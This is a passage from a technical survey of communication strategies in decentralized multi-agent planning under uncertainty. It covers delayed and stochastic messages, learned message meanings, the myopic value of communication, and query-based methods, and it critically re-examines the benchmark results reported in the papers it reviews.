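In the extended versions, LID-JESP-Comm and SPIDER-Comm, the sensors act for k steps and then spend one step communicating. With c exchanges the horizon is c(k + 1) + k, so six exchanges and k = 2 give 20 steps, of which 14 are for scanning. The planner simulates the team to collect a fixed number of representative joint beliefs, rather than preparing for every one that an exchange might produce. Each time, it adds the candidate furthest from those it already has.

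The planner works backwards from the last stretch, finding a k-step joint policy for each representative belief and storing that policy's value in every world state. After an exchange, the sensors compute their actual joint belief and follow the stored policy with the highest value for it. With ten representative beliefs, a 20-step plan has 61 trees of three nodes for each sensor, or 183 nodes, while a policy tree without communication would have 1,048,575.

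These planners were fast because a sensor's choice affected only its neighbours, and communication removes that advantage too. After an exchange, the joint belief depends on what every sensor has seen, so all their policies affect one another. LID-JESP-Comm therefore has to consider distant sensors as well. SPIDER-Comm would have to combine the policies of every branch of its tree, so it uses a greedy shortcut instead and is no longer guaranteed to find the best plan.

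For three sensors and three steps, SPIDER took 20.8 seconds and found a plan worth 141.9. SPIDER-Comm, which used the middle step for an exchange, took 0.39 seconds and found a plan worth 87.05, or 61% as much (the paper gives 66%). Losing a scanning step explains most of the gap, but the team that did not communicate also earned more per scanning step, 47.3 compared with 43.5. In this test the exchange made planning faster but did not visibly improve the sensors' choices.

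The long-horizon results need the same caution. With four sensors and k = 2, SPIDER-Comm produced 20-step plans, which the silent planners could not do. But Tasaki and colleagues don't compare those plans with repeating a short silent plan, which could use all 20 steps for scanning.

### Messages whose meaning the planner chooses

Agents that synchronize send everything. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) instead gives the planner a set of symbols with no preset meaning, and the planner determines their meanings. Sending a symbol is part of an agent's action and lowers the team's reward by a fixed amount. The other agents receive the symbol one step later as part of their observations.

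A symbol's meaning is determined by the situations in which the sender uses it, so symbols picked at random convey no information. Because the receiver knows the sender's policy, it can list the beliefs the sender might hold at that step, keep those for which the policy sends this symbol, and add up their probabilities. The result is a distribution over the part of the world that is relevant to both agents.

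The first test, Heaven or Hell, places two agents in a seven-square maze. They earn 10 for meeting in heaven and lose 10 for meeting in hell, and each of two corners is equally likely to be heaven. An agent can learn which corner is heaven by visiting a priest, which reduces the reward by 2. It can then tell the other agent in a single message, so the other doesn't need to visit the priest.

Alternating best response can't find useful communication by itself. If the receiver's policy ignores messages, sending them has no benefit, and if the sender's messages are uninformative, the receiver has no reason to use them, so the pair stays in a local optimum without communication. Spaan and colleagues therefore start every agent with a handwritten communication policy that sends its latest observation at every step, and let the agents adapt their movements to those messages. They then penalize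 messages but add a bonus for informative ones, so that the agents stop sending the rest.

If we count only the visits and the meeting reward, and ignore discounting and the 0.1 cost of each move, the main plans for two agents with a message cost of c compare as follows.

| Plan | Value |
| --- | --- |
| One agent visits the priest and tells the other | 8 − c |
| Both visit the priest and send nothing | 6 |
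| One visits, the other picks a corner at random, and the first joins it only if it is heaven | 3 |

The agents sent the message when it cost 2 or less, which is the right threshold. Above that cost, they switched to the third plan, although the second is worth twice as much. Comparing the message plan with this silent plan would therefore overstate the value of messages.

In the second test, two robots search a 3 × 3 grid for a stationary target and must tag it together. Because both know the time and each other's search route, the same symbol can mean a different square at each step, and a message meaning only "here" is enough to send the other robot straight to the target. The robots used messages when the penalty for each was below 0.05. When the penalty was higher, a robot that found the target waited for its partner. The rewards in all these runs varied only from about 6.1 to 6.6, because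 the search route usually brings the second robot to the target even without a message.

### Messages that arrive one step late

Real networks take time to deliver messages, so a robot that waits for all its teammates' observations before each action may react too slowly. *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2007) lets each agent act immediately on its own latest observation while the messages are in transit, and every agent receives them by the next step.

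The planner can still evaluate this team by its joint belief. When the agents choose an action, they all know the joint belief b from one step earlier and the joint action a that followed it. Each agent's only private information is its newest observation, whose probability depends only on b and a. The other agents learn that observation one step later, so private information never accumulates. The two equations below give the value of taking joint action a at joint belief b, first with instant messages and then with messages that arrive one step late.

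Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · max over a′ of Q(b′, a′)

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + max over β of Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · Q(b′, β(o))

Here o is the joint observation, b′ is the joint belief after it, and β is a set of rules, one per agent, that turn an agent's own observation into its next action. With instant messages, the maximum is inside the sum because the team picks the best joint action separately for each joint observation. With late messages, it is outside the sum because the team must fix the rules before any agent knows the joint observation. In Dec-Tiger there are 6,561 ways to assign joint actions to the four joint observations, but agents that each know only their own observation can carry out only 81 of them.

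Both functions are piecewise linear and convex in b, so methods for solving single-agent POMDPs can approximate them. Oliehoek and colleagues adapted one of these methods, Perseus, and obtained these values.

| | Dec-Tiger, 5 steps | Dec-Tiger, 10 steps | Dec-Tiger, 15 steps | OneDoor, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant messages | 26.80 | 60.29 | 93.59 | 0.140 |
| Messages one step late | 10.68 | 34.59 | 53.16 | 0.080 |

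In OneDoor, two robots must pass through the same doorway without colliding. The best plan without communication scores 15.18 on ten steps of Dec-Tiger, so delayed messages provide 43% of the gain from instant ones. That is close to the share in the earlier three-step example.

The planning step, however, takes much more computation, because the solver has to consider every set of rules, and box pushing has more than a million of them. Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Tree-based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication*, organize the choice as a tree. In Dec-Tiger, the planner first picks one of nine joint actions for the case in which both agents hear left. This settles agent 1's action for the case in which agent 1 hears left and agent 2 hears right, so the planner only chooses among agent 2's three actions. It then chooses among agent 1's three actions for the opposite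 case, which determines the joint action for the last case. Different branches often lead to the same remaining problem, and storing its solution made planning up to a thousand times faster. A version that prunes branches with bounds used little memory but was sometimes slower than the plain method.

Oliehoek and Spaan also explain why agents should use their private observations instead of acting only on the last joint belief. The available rules include ignoring those observations, so allowing the other rules can't make the best plan worse. Their example is protection equipment in a power grid, which has to respond to a cable failure before it hears from other stations.

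### Longer and irregular delays

The argument fails when the delay is two steps. When the agents choose an action, each agent's last two observations are still private. The newer observation depends on the previous joint action, which depended on the older private observations. A joint belief about the world is therefore no longer enough to predict what happens next, and the planner must also know which rules the agents used at the previous step. In Dec-Tiger, there are 81 possible pairs of rules for each belief. The coordinator method of Nayyar and colleagues still applies, but the computation it needs rises steeply with each extra step of delay.

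In practice, a communication link is usually fast but sometimes slow. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays* (2008), assume that the agents synchronize before acting with some probability p, and otherwise one step later. The value of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the average of the two future values above, weighted by p and 1 − p. The result is exact if no message is more than one step late.

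During longer outages, each agent instead calculates the probabilities of everything that might have happened since the last synchronization, using only what all agents know, and they all take the joint action with the highest average value. The agents ignore their own recent observations while the link is down, but their actions stay coordinated. In tests with delays of up to three steps, this method did better than a planner based on the assumption that all future messages would arrive instantly.

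Their main test problem is a maze in which two robots must reach the same corner and then declare that they have arrived. A robot observes only whether it is in the corner itself, so it has to learn from its partner when to declare. Over ten steps in a small maze, the team earned 5.73 with instant synchronization and 2.61 when synchronization always came one step late. In a variant, the link was instant everywhere except along the route with the smaller penalty. The planner chose the route with the larger penalty, where the link was instant, and the team earned 5.22.

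The experiments also show that planning for a perfect link is risky. In a larger maze, a plan that assumed instant synchronization did far worse when every synchronization came late, while a plan made for a probability p = 0.5 of instant synchronization did well at every actual value of p. The size of the effect depends on the problem. In GridSmall, a small meeting problem, the value stayed near 5.9 for every p.

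### Communication that depends on states and actions

In March 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues put such cases into one model, the semi-decentralized POMDP (SDec-POMDP). Each agent has a communication time, a random variable for how long it must wait before it can share information again. Its distribution can depend on the state, the joint action and the previous waiting times. For example, a robot that drives behind a hill might lose contact for a random period, and a good plan would account for that before the robot goes there.

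The shared information goes into a common memory called a blackboard. Selector functions determine where memories, actions and observations go. If an agent's waiting time is zero, its history goes to the blackboard, it receives what the other connected agents have put there, and it chooses its action using a joint policy based on the blackboard. If the waiting time is above zero, the agent records only its own actions and observations and follows its own policy. Some agents can therefore act as a centralized team while others act alone, and the groups change during a run.

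Different switch settings give the older models. If the switches never pass anything on, the model is a Dec-POMDP, and if they pass on everything at every step, it is an MPOMDP. If agents receive the blackboard as it stood k steps ago, the model describes a team whose messages arrive k steps late. The Dec-POMDP-Com is also a special case, because its messages can be rewritten as ordinary actions and observations. The general problem is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP.

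Al-Husseini and colleagues call all these models equivalent, but the models can't be equally hard to solve, since a finite-horizon MPOMDP is only PSPACE-complete. Their translation from the new model to the MPOMDP puts entire histories into single observations, which makes the translated problem enormous. The result is useful because it shows that each older model is a special case of the new one.

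The paper also describes earlier communication models as ones where actions don't affect later chances to communicate. The 2008 maze with a state-dependent link is a counterexample, although it had no exact planner.

The new exact planner, RS-SDA*, extends RS-MAA*. At each step, its unfinished plan has one part that gives an action for each agent's own history and another, used when the agents are connected, that gives a joint action for each joint history. The second part can be very large. Dec-Tiger has 65,536 joint observation histories by the ninth step, but the planner merges all those with the same joint belief, which leaves 17 groups if the agents have listened at every step. Once the agents are connected, the planner can also find their best joint actions by ordinary dynamic programming over beliefs and reuse the results.

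RS-SDA* uses only a special case of the model. Its input is a list of states and joint actions that allow sharing, so the experiments don't test long random waiting times.

### What the opportunities to share were worth

The next table compares three teams on each problem. The first never shares, the second shares when the rules described earlier allow it, and the third shares everything at every step.

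| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Sharing when possible | Full sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| FireFighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, survey-site beacons | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, drill-site beacons | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Maritime evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

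The scores in the Dec-Tiger row are for different versions of the problem. The paper describes the problem with a hearing accuracy of 75%, but 15.18 is the known score for agents that don't communicate and hear correctly 85% of the time, and 60.51 also fits 85%. The middle score is the exact value for agents that hear correctly 75% of the time and whose sharing never fails. It doesn't fit 85% accuracy or the rule that sharing succeeds only 75% of the time.

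For such agents, two sounds agree with probability 0.625, and opening the door opposite them is then worth 13 on average. Otherwise the agents listen again. Over ten steps this gives

−2 + 0.625 × (13 + 27.215) + 0.375 × 30.905 = 34.72

where 27.215 and 30.905 are the paper's own scores for sharing when possible over eight and nine steps. The same sum reproduces the nine-step score from the shorter horizons. The runs evidently used 75% as the hearing accuracy in the middle column and left out the failures of sharing.

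The rules as described would give a higher score than the table shows. Suppose the agents hear correctly 85% of the time and sharing succeeds 75% of the time when both listen. In one simple plan, they open a door whenever sharing succeeds and their latest sounds agree, and otherwise forget everything and listen again. This plan earns 46.7 over ten steps, so imperfect sharing recovers at least 70% of the gain from full sharing, rather than the 43% in the table.

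Sharing helps in Dec-Tiger mainly because it lets both agents open the same door, as in the earlier two-step example. In FireFighting, where observations are weak evidence, even full sharing adds only 0.09. The agents can also share only when they fight the same house, which leaves the other two burning. The best plan with sharing had exactly the same value as the best silent plan at every horizon tested.

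In the evacuation problem, the benefit of communication depends on the number of steps. Over six steps, all three teams score about 3.2. Over seven, the full-sharing team scores 6.62, which suggests that the aircraft and the ship need at least seven steps to complete a delivery. The silent team scores only 3.27 because neither vehicle can tell whether the other has reached the hospital, there is no time to wait, and a solo attempt carries a large penalty. The sharing rules let the vehicles communicate near the hospital, which is enough to reach 96% of the full-sharing score.

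Location matters in the same way for the Mars rovers. Drilling requires both rovers at once, so a rover can use beacons near the drilling sites to learn whether its partner is ready, and plans with these beacons score nearly as high as plans with full sharing. Beacons near the sampling sites, where one rover can work alone, don't improve the score in six-step plans, though they help a little in four-step plans. In box pushing, sharing adds only about one point to a score near 100.

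The planners ran with limits of 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. RS-MAA*, which computed the silent scores, ran out of memory on box pushing at five steps. The 2023 version reached ten steps on that problem, so the failure probably lies in the new implementation or its settings. RS-SDA* ran out of memory on the evacuation problem at eight steps. The paper still reports values for these runs, 107.73 and 10.61, without explaining how it obtained them.

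Planning for partial sharing can also take longer than planning for no sharing or full sharing. For the rovers with survey-site beacons over six steps, RS-SDA* took 143 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the silent team and 3 seconds for full sharing. The planner had to prepare different actions for connected and separated agents, and Al-Husseini and colleagues attribute the slow runs to how few histories it can merge in some problems.

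## Experiments with agents that decide during execution when to communicate

The plans in the previous section fix before execution when agents share their histories or what their messages mean, and they require a lot of computation. *Decentralized Communication Strategies for Coordinated Multi-Agent Policies* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) uses less computation by planning as if all agents shared every observation without penalty. The agents then work out during execution when they need to communicate.

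### Speaking when it would change the joint action

The centralized plan assigns a joint action to each joint belief. No agent knows the joint belief during execution, so each one keeps a tree of all the joint beliefs the team might hold. It builds the tree only from the starting belief, the joint actions so far and any messages, which all agents know, and leaves out its own unsent observations. All agents therefore have the same tree and choose the joint action with the highest average value over its branches.

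Without messages, the team is overly cautious. In Dec-Tiger, the tree always gives equal weight to the two doors, so the agents listen forever. Messages add the agents' private observations to the tree.

1. It finds the best joint action for the shared tree.
2. It removes the branches that contradict its own observations and finds the best joint action for the rest.
3. It compares the two actions on the remaining branches. If the new one is better by more than the message cost, it broadcasts everything it has observed and not yet sent.
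4. All agents remove the branches that the message contradicts and repeat the check until nobody wants to speak.

Roth's thesis works through an example in Dec-Tiger with a hearing accuracy of 70%. After one round of listening, the tree has four branches. Both agents heard left with probability 0.29, both heard right with probability 0.29, and each mixed case has probability 0.21. If agent 1 heard left, it keeps two branches, and listening is still the best action, so it sends no message. If it hears left again, opening the right door together is worth 34.2 over the rest of the task, and listening is worth 32.8. The difference exceeds the small message cost in this example, so agent 1 sends both sounds. If agent 2 has heard right twice, it replies, the sounds cancel out, and both agents listen. Otherwise they open the right door.

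The table shows averages over 20,000 runs of six steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agents in the third row spoke at random, each with probability 0.2 per step.

| | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share everything at every step | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| Speak when it changes the joint action | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Speak at random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Never speak (always listen) | −9.37 | 0 | 0 |

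The rule achieves 89% of the gain from full sharing with 18% of the messages. Each message carries about three observations, though, so the saving is about half if communication is measured by the number of observations sent. The reward is lower than with full sharing because these agents always listen at least twice, even when their first sounds match.

A silent team can also do better than always listening. If agent 1 alone opens a door at the sixth step whenever its five sounds favour one side by at least three, the team earns about −7.7, which hardly changes the comparison.

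In the broadcast channel problem, the rule matched full sharing's score of 5.23 with fewer than half the messages. Randomly chosen speakers scored 5.26, so this result is not evidence that the rule helps.

Roth points out that the evidence the team shares is biased. An agent communicates only if its observations would change the plan, so it reports surprising evidence but not evidence that supports the current plan. One misleading observation can then sway the whole team.

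The rule also overestimates the value of waiting. In the example above, the agent gains only 1.5 points by speaking, so it would stay silent if each message carried a 2-point penalty. But the value of listening, 32.8, assumes that all agents share everything without penalty from the next step on. An agent that waits will have to take the penalty for a similar message later.

### What a message is worth now

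The standard estimate makes the opposite assumption, that there will be no later messages at all. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, analyse it for Dec-MDPs in which agents don't affect each other's transitions or observations. If either agent speaks, both exchange their local states and the team pays C once. For agent 1 in state s₁, the value of communicating is

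VoC = Σ Pr(s₂) · [V*(s₁, s₂) − C − V(s₁, s₂)]

where the sum runs over the states s₂ that agent 2 might be in. V is the expected reward if the agents carry on with their current plan, and V* is the expected reward if they exchange states and follow the best new plan from there. The agent speaks if the result is positive. The estimate is called myopic because it relies on two simplifications, that the other agent will never speak and that nobody will speak after this step.

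The team communicates too often if each agent ignores the possibility that the other will start an exchange. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 finds a sample of type A or B with equal probability. The team earns 2 points in any case and 10 more if agent 2 collects the same type. Agent 2 is heading for an A and would have to change course for a B. After finding a B, agent 1 values an exchange at 10 − C. Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 found and values an exchange at 5 − C. If C is below 5, agent 2 always asks for an exchange, although agent 1 would have started one whenever it found a B. The corrected rule leaves the decision to agent 1, which halves the number of exchanges.

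| Cost of an exchange | Myopic rule | Corrected rule | No exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.75 | 7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

With the myopic rule, the team does better when an exchange costs 5 than when it costs 4.5.

The error can make communicating worse than silence. Suppose each agent correctly calculates the value of speaking in its current state, and agent 1 gets 2 while agent 2 gets 1. Both sums may include the same combination of states, worth 4. If both agents speak, the team collects that 4 only once, and the total is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. If only agent 1 speaks, the total is 2. Becker and colleagues therefore choose the two agents' communication rules together, counting each combination once. Finding the best pair can take exponential time, so they use hill climbing, which can stop at a local optimum. Agents that know each other's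 rules can also learn from silence, as in the earlier Dec-Tiger plan in which an agent speaks only after hearing "left".

The bias can instead be toward too little communication if messages are one-way, as in Roth's scheme. Two agents' observations may be worth sending together even if neither is worth sending alone, and an agent that expects its partner to stay silent will then not send its own.

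Myopic agents speak too early because they assume they will have no later chance. In a second example, agent 1 may have news at one step and agent 2 at the next. For communication costs between 0.5 and 1, the myopic agents each speak as soon as they have news, for an average of one exchange per run. With the correction, an agent compares the value of speaking now with the expected value of being able to speak one step later, and waits if waiting has the higher value. Becker and colleagues report that this cuts the average to half an exchange without losing any reward.

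A method that combines both corrections plans the exchanges for the next few steps. On a six-step problem with two Mars rovers, it achieved a higher value than the myopic rule, and its value fell smoothly as the cost of communication rose. Without lookahead, planning took about 50% longer than the myopic rule's 11 seconds. In a second test, two satellites earned a large bonus for starting the same scan together. The myopic rule made the first satellite communicate as soon as it finished its own scan, although the useful information was whether the second satellite had finished. The combined method did better than the myopic rule at every communication cost except when exchanges were free or the cost was too high to use them.

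Even with a long lookahead, the agents wrongly avoid situations that are worthwhile only if they can coordinate later, because their ordinary actions still come from a plan without messages.

### Keeping the list of possible histories short

Roth's tree also takes more memory the longer the agents are silent. It grows fourfold with every step in Dec-Tiger and 25-fold in box pushing, where it reaches about 10^14 joint histories after ten silent steps.

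Roth's remedy is a particle filter, which stores a fixed number of randomly sampled joint histories. The agents use the same random numbers, so they all hold the same sample. In six-step Dec-Tiger, 500 samples did clearly worse than the full tree. The sample was sometimes lopsided enough to make the team open a door after each agent had heard only one sound. With 5,000 samples, the results came close to those of the full tree, but the samples took more storage than the tree, since six steps produce at most 4^5 = 1,024 joint histories before the last action. Sampling saves memory only when the agents go longer without communicating.

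MAOP-COMM, the method in Wu, Zilberstein and Chen's *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication* (2009), instead merges histories that lead to the same behaviour. The journal version is *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (2011). All agents keep the same pool of possible joint histories and compute the same set of rules from it, one per agent, much as in the coordinator method described earlier. Each agent then looks up its own history in its rule, so it can use private observations without announcing them, which Roth's agents can't do.

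If a rule gives two of an agent's histories the same future policy, only one of them, chosen at random, stays in the pool. Wu and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if the future policies are optimal. Finding optimal policies would mean solving the whole problem, so their program compares only the next action and keeps at most one history per action. After the next observation, a box-pushing robot has at most 4 × 5 = 20 possible histories, and the team has at most 400 pairs.

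Comparing histories only by their next action discards information needed in Dec-Tiger. After one round of listening, an agent should listen again whether it heard left or right, so the two histories merge. The agent then loses the first sound, which it needs at the third step to decide whether to open a door.

Merging can leave a pool of joint histories that no longer matches what is happening. So an agent asks for an exchange when its latest observation has a probability below a threshold ε, given the pool and whatever the others may have observed. After the exchange, the pool contains only the true joint history. If the channel is down, the agents continue and exchange later. The test checks for errors in the pool and does not estimate the value of the information. In Dec-Tiger, with the paper's threshold of 0.01, the test would never trigger an exchange, because neither sound is ever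 that unlikely.

The table gives total rewards over 100 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and in brackets the share of steps that included communication. Messages carried no penalty. Roth's rule used 100 samples, and Wu and colleagues report that more samples didn't help on these problems.

| | No messages | MAOP-COMM | Roth's rule | Full sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 15.3 | 17.1 (12%) | 14.9 (78%) | 24.7 |
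| Box pushing | −16.0 | 442.0 (12%) | 296.5 (60%) | 880.5 |
| Soccer, 2 × 3 grid | 1,157.8 | 1,933.9 (15%) | 1,441.6 (31%) | 1,933.6 |
| Soccer, 3 × 3 grid | 803.6 | 1,679.5 (27%) | 1,044.4 (71%) | 1,808.2 |

In the soccer problem, two agents try to score against one opponent, and the larger version has 16,131 states. MAOP-COMM performed better than Roth's rule on all four problems and communicated much less. On the small soccer field, it performed as well as full sharing while communicating in 15% of the steps.

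The box-pushing row overstates the value of messages. Two robots that stood still would score −20, so the silent planner achieved almost nothing. This version of the problem has noisy observations and restarts from a random position, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

### Counting the cost of each message

*Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2016) introduced OB-MAP, which accounts for communication cost, unlike MAOP-COMM. It also drops the shared pool. Each agent discards every joint history that contradicts its own observations, predicts what its teammates will do in each remaining one, and picks its best response. This lets each agent use everything it knows, but the agents' lists of histories diverge and their predictions about each other can be wrong. To limit memory, each agent groups similar histories and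 keeps a fixed number of them, 20 in the first two tests below.

An OB-MAP agent speaks if

−C + Σₖ pₖ · max over a of Q(bₖ, a)

is at least as high as the value of its best action without speaking. Here pₖ is the probability of the k-th history on the agent's list, bₖ is the joint belief that goes with it, and Q estimates the reward for a joint action a. The sum is the value of knowing the joint belief before choosing. It includes what the agent would learn from its teammates but leaves out what they would learn from the agent.

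The table gives rewards over 100 steps, with the number of exchanges in brackets. In the middle column, each exchange carried a penalty of 5 in Dec-Tiger, 0.1 on the grid and 2 for the rovers.

| | Free exchanges | Exchanges with a cost | No exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec-Tiger, MAOP-COMM | −62.9 (24.5) | −185.3 (24.5) | −207.0 |
| Dec-Tiger, OB-MAP | 207.3 (36.3) | −6.7 (7.6) | −128.8 |
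| 3 × 3 grid, MAOP-COMM | 25.4 (32.2) | 22.2 (32.2) | 15.6 |
| 3 × 3 grid, OB-MAP | 25.3 (68.3) | 21.7 (0.6) | 21.5 |
| Mars rovers, MAOP-COMM | 150.9 (15.5) | 119.7 (15.5) | 43.5 |
| Mars rovers, OB-MAP | 284.6 (30.9) | 222.6 (15.9) | 141.9 |

OB-MAP communicates less as the price rises, and on the grid a cost of 0.1 is enough to make it almost silent. Its advantage on the rover problem comes mostly from elsewhere. With a cost of 2, the two methods communicate equally often and OB-MAP leads by 103 points. With no exchanges at all, it leads by 98. It is the better planner because its agents act on more of what they know, and its communication rule adds little to that lead. (MAOP-COMM's 24.5 exchanges in Dec-Tiger also mean that it ran with a threshold well above 0.01.)

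The Dec-Tiger scores are all poor. The scores near −200 suggest that the experiments used the standard rewards, under which agents that repeat the optimal three-step plan without communicating earn 169.3. The two-step plan with one exchange, from the section on proofs about messages, earns 541 when repeated 50 times, or 291 if each exchange subtracts 5 from the reward. OB-MAP scored 207.3 without that penalty and −6.7 with it. Both planners estimate future reward by assuming that the agents will soon see the state, so a step without communication looks nearly harmless.

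### Asking instead of telling

An agent deciding whether to send a message has to guess whether its teammates will use it, whereas an agent that asks a question knows what it will do with the answer. *QueryPOMDP*, by Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, builds on this difference. It first computes the best joint policy for agents that can all see the whole state, which is easy. It then takes one agent at a time and assumes that its teammates follow that policy. The agent faces an ordinary POMDP in which it can ask for a teammate's position, for a penalty. A standard solver treats asking like any other action and accounts for later chances to ask, so it avoids one of the two myopic errors.

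In one example, two robots in rooms joined by a narrow doorway must swap sides without colliding. When questions were free and the robots' moves sometimes failed, a robot asked about 7.7 questions per run. At a cost of 0.3, it asked about 1.3, all near the doorway on its own side.

In larger tests, asking a question reduced the reward by 0.1 and got an answer 80% of the time, but only in certain areas. A robot received a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, and the team received a penalty of 20 if both robots were in a danger spot at once. The table shows average discounted rewards on four of the eight maps.

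| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Pentagon | CIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | −1.83 | 0.90 | 5.64 | 5.31 |
| Ask at every step | 1.96 | 2.25 | 5.04 | 3.29 |
| QueryPOMDP | 5.13 | 3.60 | 6.44 | 5.26 |
| See the whole state | 5.79 | 5.25 | 7.61 | 5.31 |

On the CIT map the robots rarely meet, and QueryPOMDP loses almost nothing by asking rarely. On Map 1 it gets within 0.7 points of robots that see everything. The robots that never ask are a weak comparison, however, because they plan as if the other robot did not exist. A robot that knew its partner's policy could avoid many collisions without asking, by waiting or timing its moves, so part of QueryPOMDP's 7-point gain over them on Map 1 comes from better planning.

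QueryPOMDP falsely assumes that teammates always see the whole state. This does the least harm where agents seldom affect each other, as in these maps. Melo and colleagues also tested the method on a version of FireFighting in which questions were never answered. The agents learned not to ask and scored −7.68 over six steps, compared with −7.18 for the optimal plan.

### Agreeing on an action with different information

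Roth's agents always agree because they ignore observations they haven't shared, while OB-MAP's agents use those observations and may disagree. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, December 2025) tries to use unshared observations with less risk of disagreement. It considers two agents that have shared only some of their observations. Each agent lists everything its partner might have observed and works out the best joint action for each case, as if both had all the data. This gives the probability that each joint action is best. If the action most likely to be best has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, it asks to exchange data.

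The agent then repeats the calculation from its partner's point of view, for each thing the partner might have seen, to find the probability that the partner will choose the same action. If both probabilities are 1, the agents are certain to choose the same action, and it is the best one given all the data. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the two probabilities to estimate the chance of this outcome. The product is an approximation because both probabilities depend on the same unknown observations.

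In a simple test, two robots look for fires on a 2 × 2 grid, and the reward measures how certain they are about each square. Each robot has privately observed that the right-hand square is empty. Based only on its own observation, each would check that square again, but the two observations combined leave the lower square more uncertain. Under the new method, both robots move down without communicating, because each takes into account what the other has probably seen.

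Even the right joint action can earn less than expected, because agents with partial data know less at the end. In its last step, the method therefore estimates the gap between the reward expected with all the data and the reward expected with the agent's own data. If the average gap, relative to the expected reward, exceeds a threshold δ, the agents exchange data. (The printed definition reverses this inequality, but the experiments use it as stated here.) The table shows the results on a 4 × 4 grid, averaged over 75 runs with four rounds of planning each.

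| | Rounds with mismatched choices | Rounds with an exchange | Score, given all the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sharing | 0% | 100% | −7.44 |
| No sharing | 50% | 0% | −7.57 |
| Earlier method, own data only | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 |
| New method, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 |
| New method, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 |

Full sharing scored only 0.13 higher than no sharing, while the reported spread of each score is 0.4 to 0.5, so the results only weakly support the ranking. The lower δ made the agents exchange data five times as often. This improved their own estimates of the fire (the second agent's score rose from −8.08 to −7.81) but barely changed the score based on all the data. The guarantee was loose in these runs. With ε at 0.8, an agent could choose an action that had only a 20% chance of being the best, and the agents still chose different actions in a quarter of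 the rounds.

The method's main limit is that it is open-loop. It compares fixed sequences of joint actions and ignores that the agents will react to what they observe. Even the full-sharing benchmark in the table has this restriction. In Dec-Tiger, listening would have no benefit under such planning except that it loses less than opening the wrong door. Replanning after a few actions helps, but each new plan undervalues information in the same way. This matters less in the fire problem, because the reward itself measures how much the robots know. The computation also grows with the product of the two agents' numbers of possible unshared histories, and the paper covers only two agents.

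### Sharing only a suggested action

In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) test how much worse a team performs when its agents share only suggested joint actions. At each step, every agent suggests the joint action it would choose if it controlled the whole team and had only its own observations. The others know its policy, so they can list the beliefs it might hold and keep only those that lead to this suggestion. One agent then multiplies its own belief by the beliefs it has inferred for the others, normalizes the product, looks up the best joint action in the centralized plan, and announces it.

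The method requires solving one single-agent POMDP for a centralized plan and another for each agent's extra plan. Sending a message does not reduce the reward, and every message arrives. The table shows average discounted rewards over 2,000 runs of 50 steps.

| | Dec-Tiger | Box pushing, noisy observations | Mars rovers, random start | Meeting on 27 squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share all observations | 59.5 | 204.3 | 23.9 | 2.2 |
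| Share suggested actions | 58.5 | 199.8 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| One agent controls everyone | 34.3 | 178.8 | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss from sharing suggestions only | 2% | 2% | 17% | 27% |

In Dec-Tiger, a suggestion usually conveys the same information as the sound the sender heard. An agent that controlled both players would do best to open a door after a single sound. (Repeatedly listening once and then opening a door is worth about 34.5, which agrees with the 34.3 in the table.) The partner can therefore infer from the suggestion "open right" that the sender heard left.

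In the rover problem, many different beliefs lead to the same suggested action, so the listener can't tell which belief the sender holds. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tried a more detailed message that identifies the region of the policy that the sender's belief falls in. With it, the rovers scored 23.9, the same as with full sharing, so the whole loss came from how little a suggested action reveals about the sender's belief.

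The original benchmarks were too easy for this test, so Asmar and Kochenderfer added random starts, noisier sensors and larger grids. In the original broadcast channel problem, one agent that controlled everyone scored 9.4, the same as a team that shared everything. Suggestions also don't save bandwidth on these problems. A rover has 36 joint actions to suggest but only eight possible observations to report, and Dec-Tiger has nine joint actions and two sounds. Suggestions are more appealing for teams that include people, who may find it easier to propose an action than to report everything they have seen. For such a team, the strongest assumption is that each agent knows exactly which policy produced a teammate's suggestion, and the experiments don't test what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

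## Evidence from learned and language-model teams

All the planners described so far start from a complete model of the problem, including the probability of every next state and observation. Nobody can write down such a model for two robots tidying a house or a group of language models reading contracts. Instead, the agents learn by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), or a designer gives instructions to a language model already trained on text.

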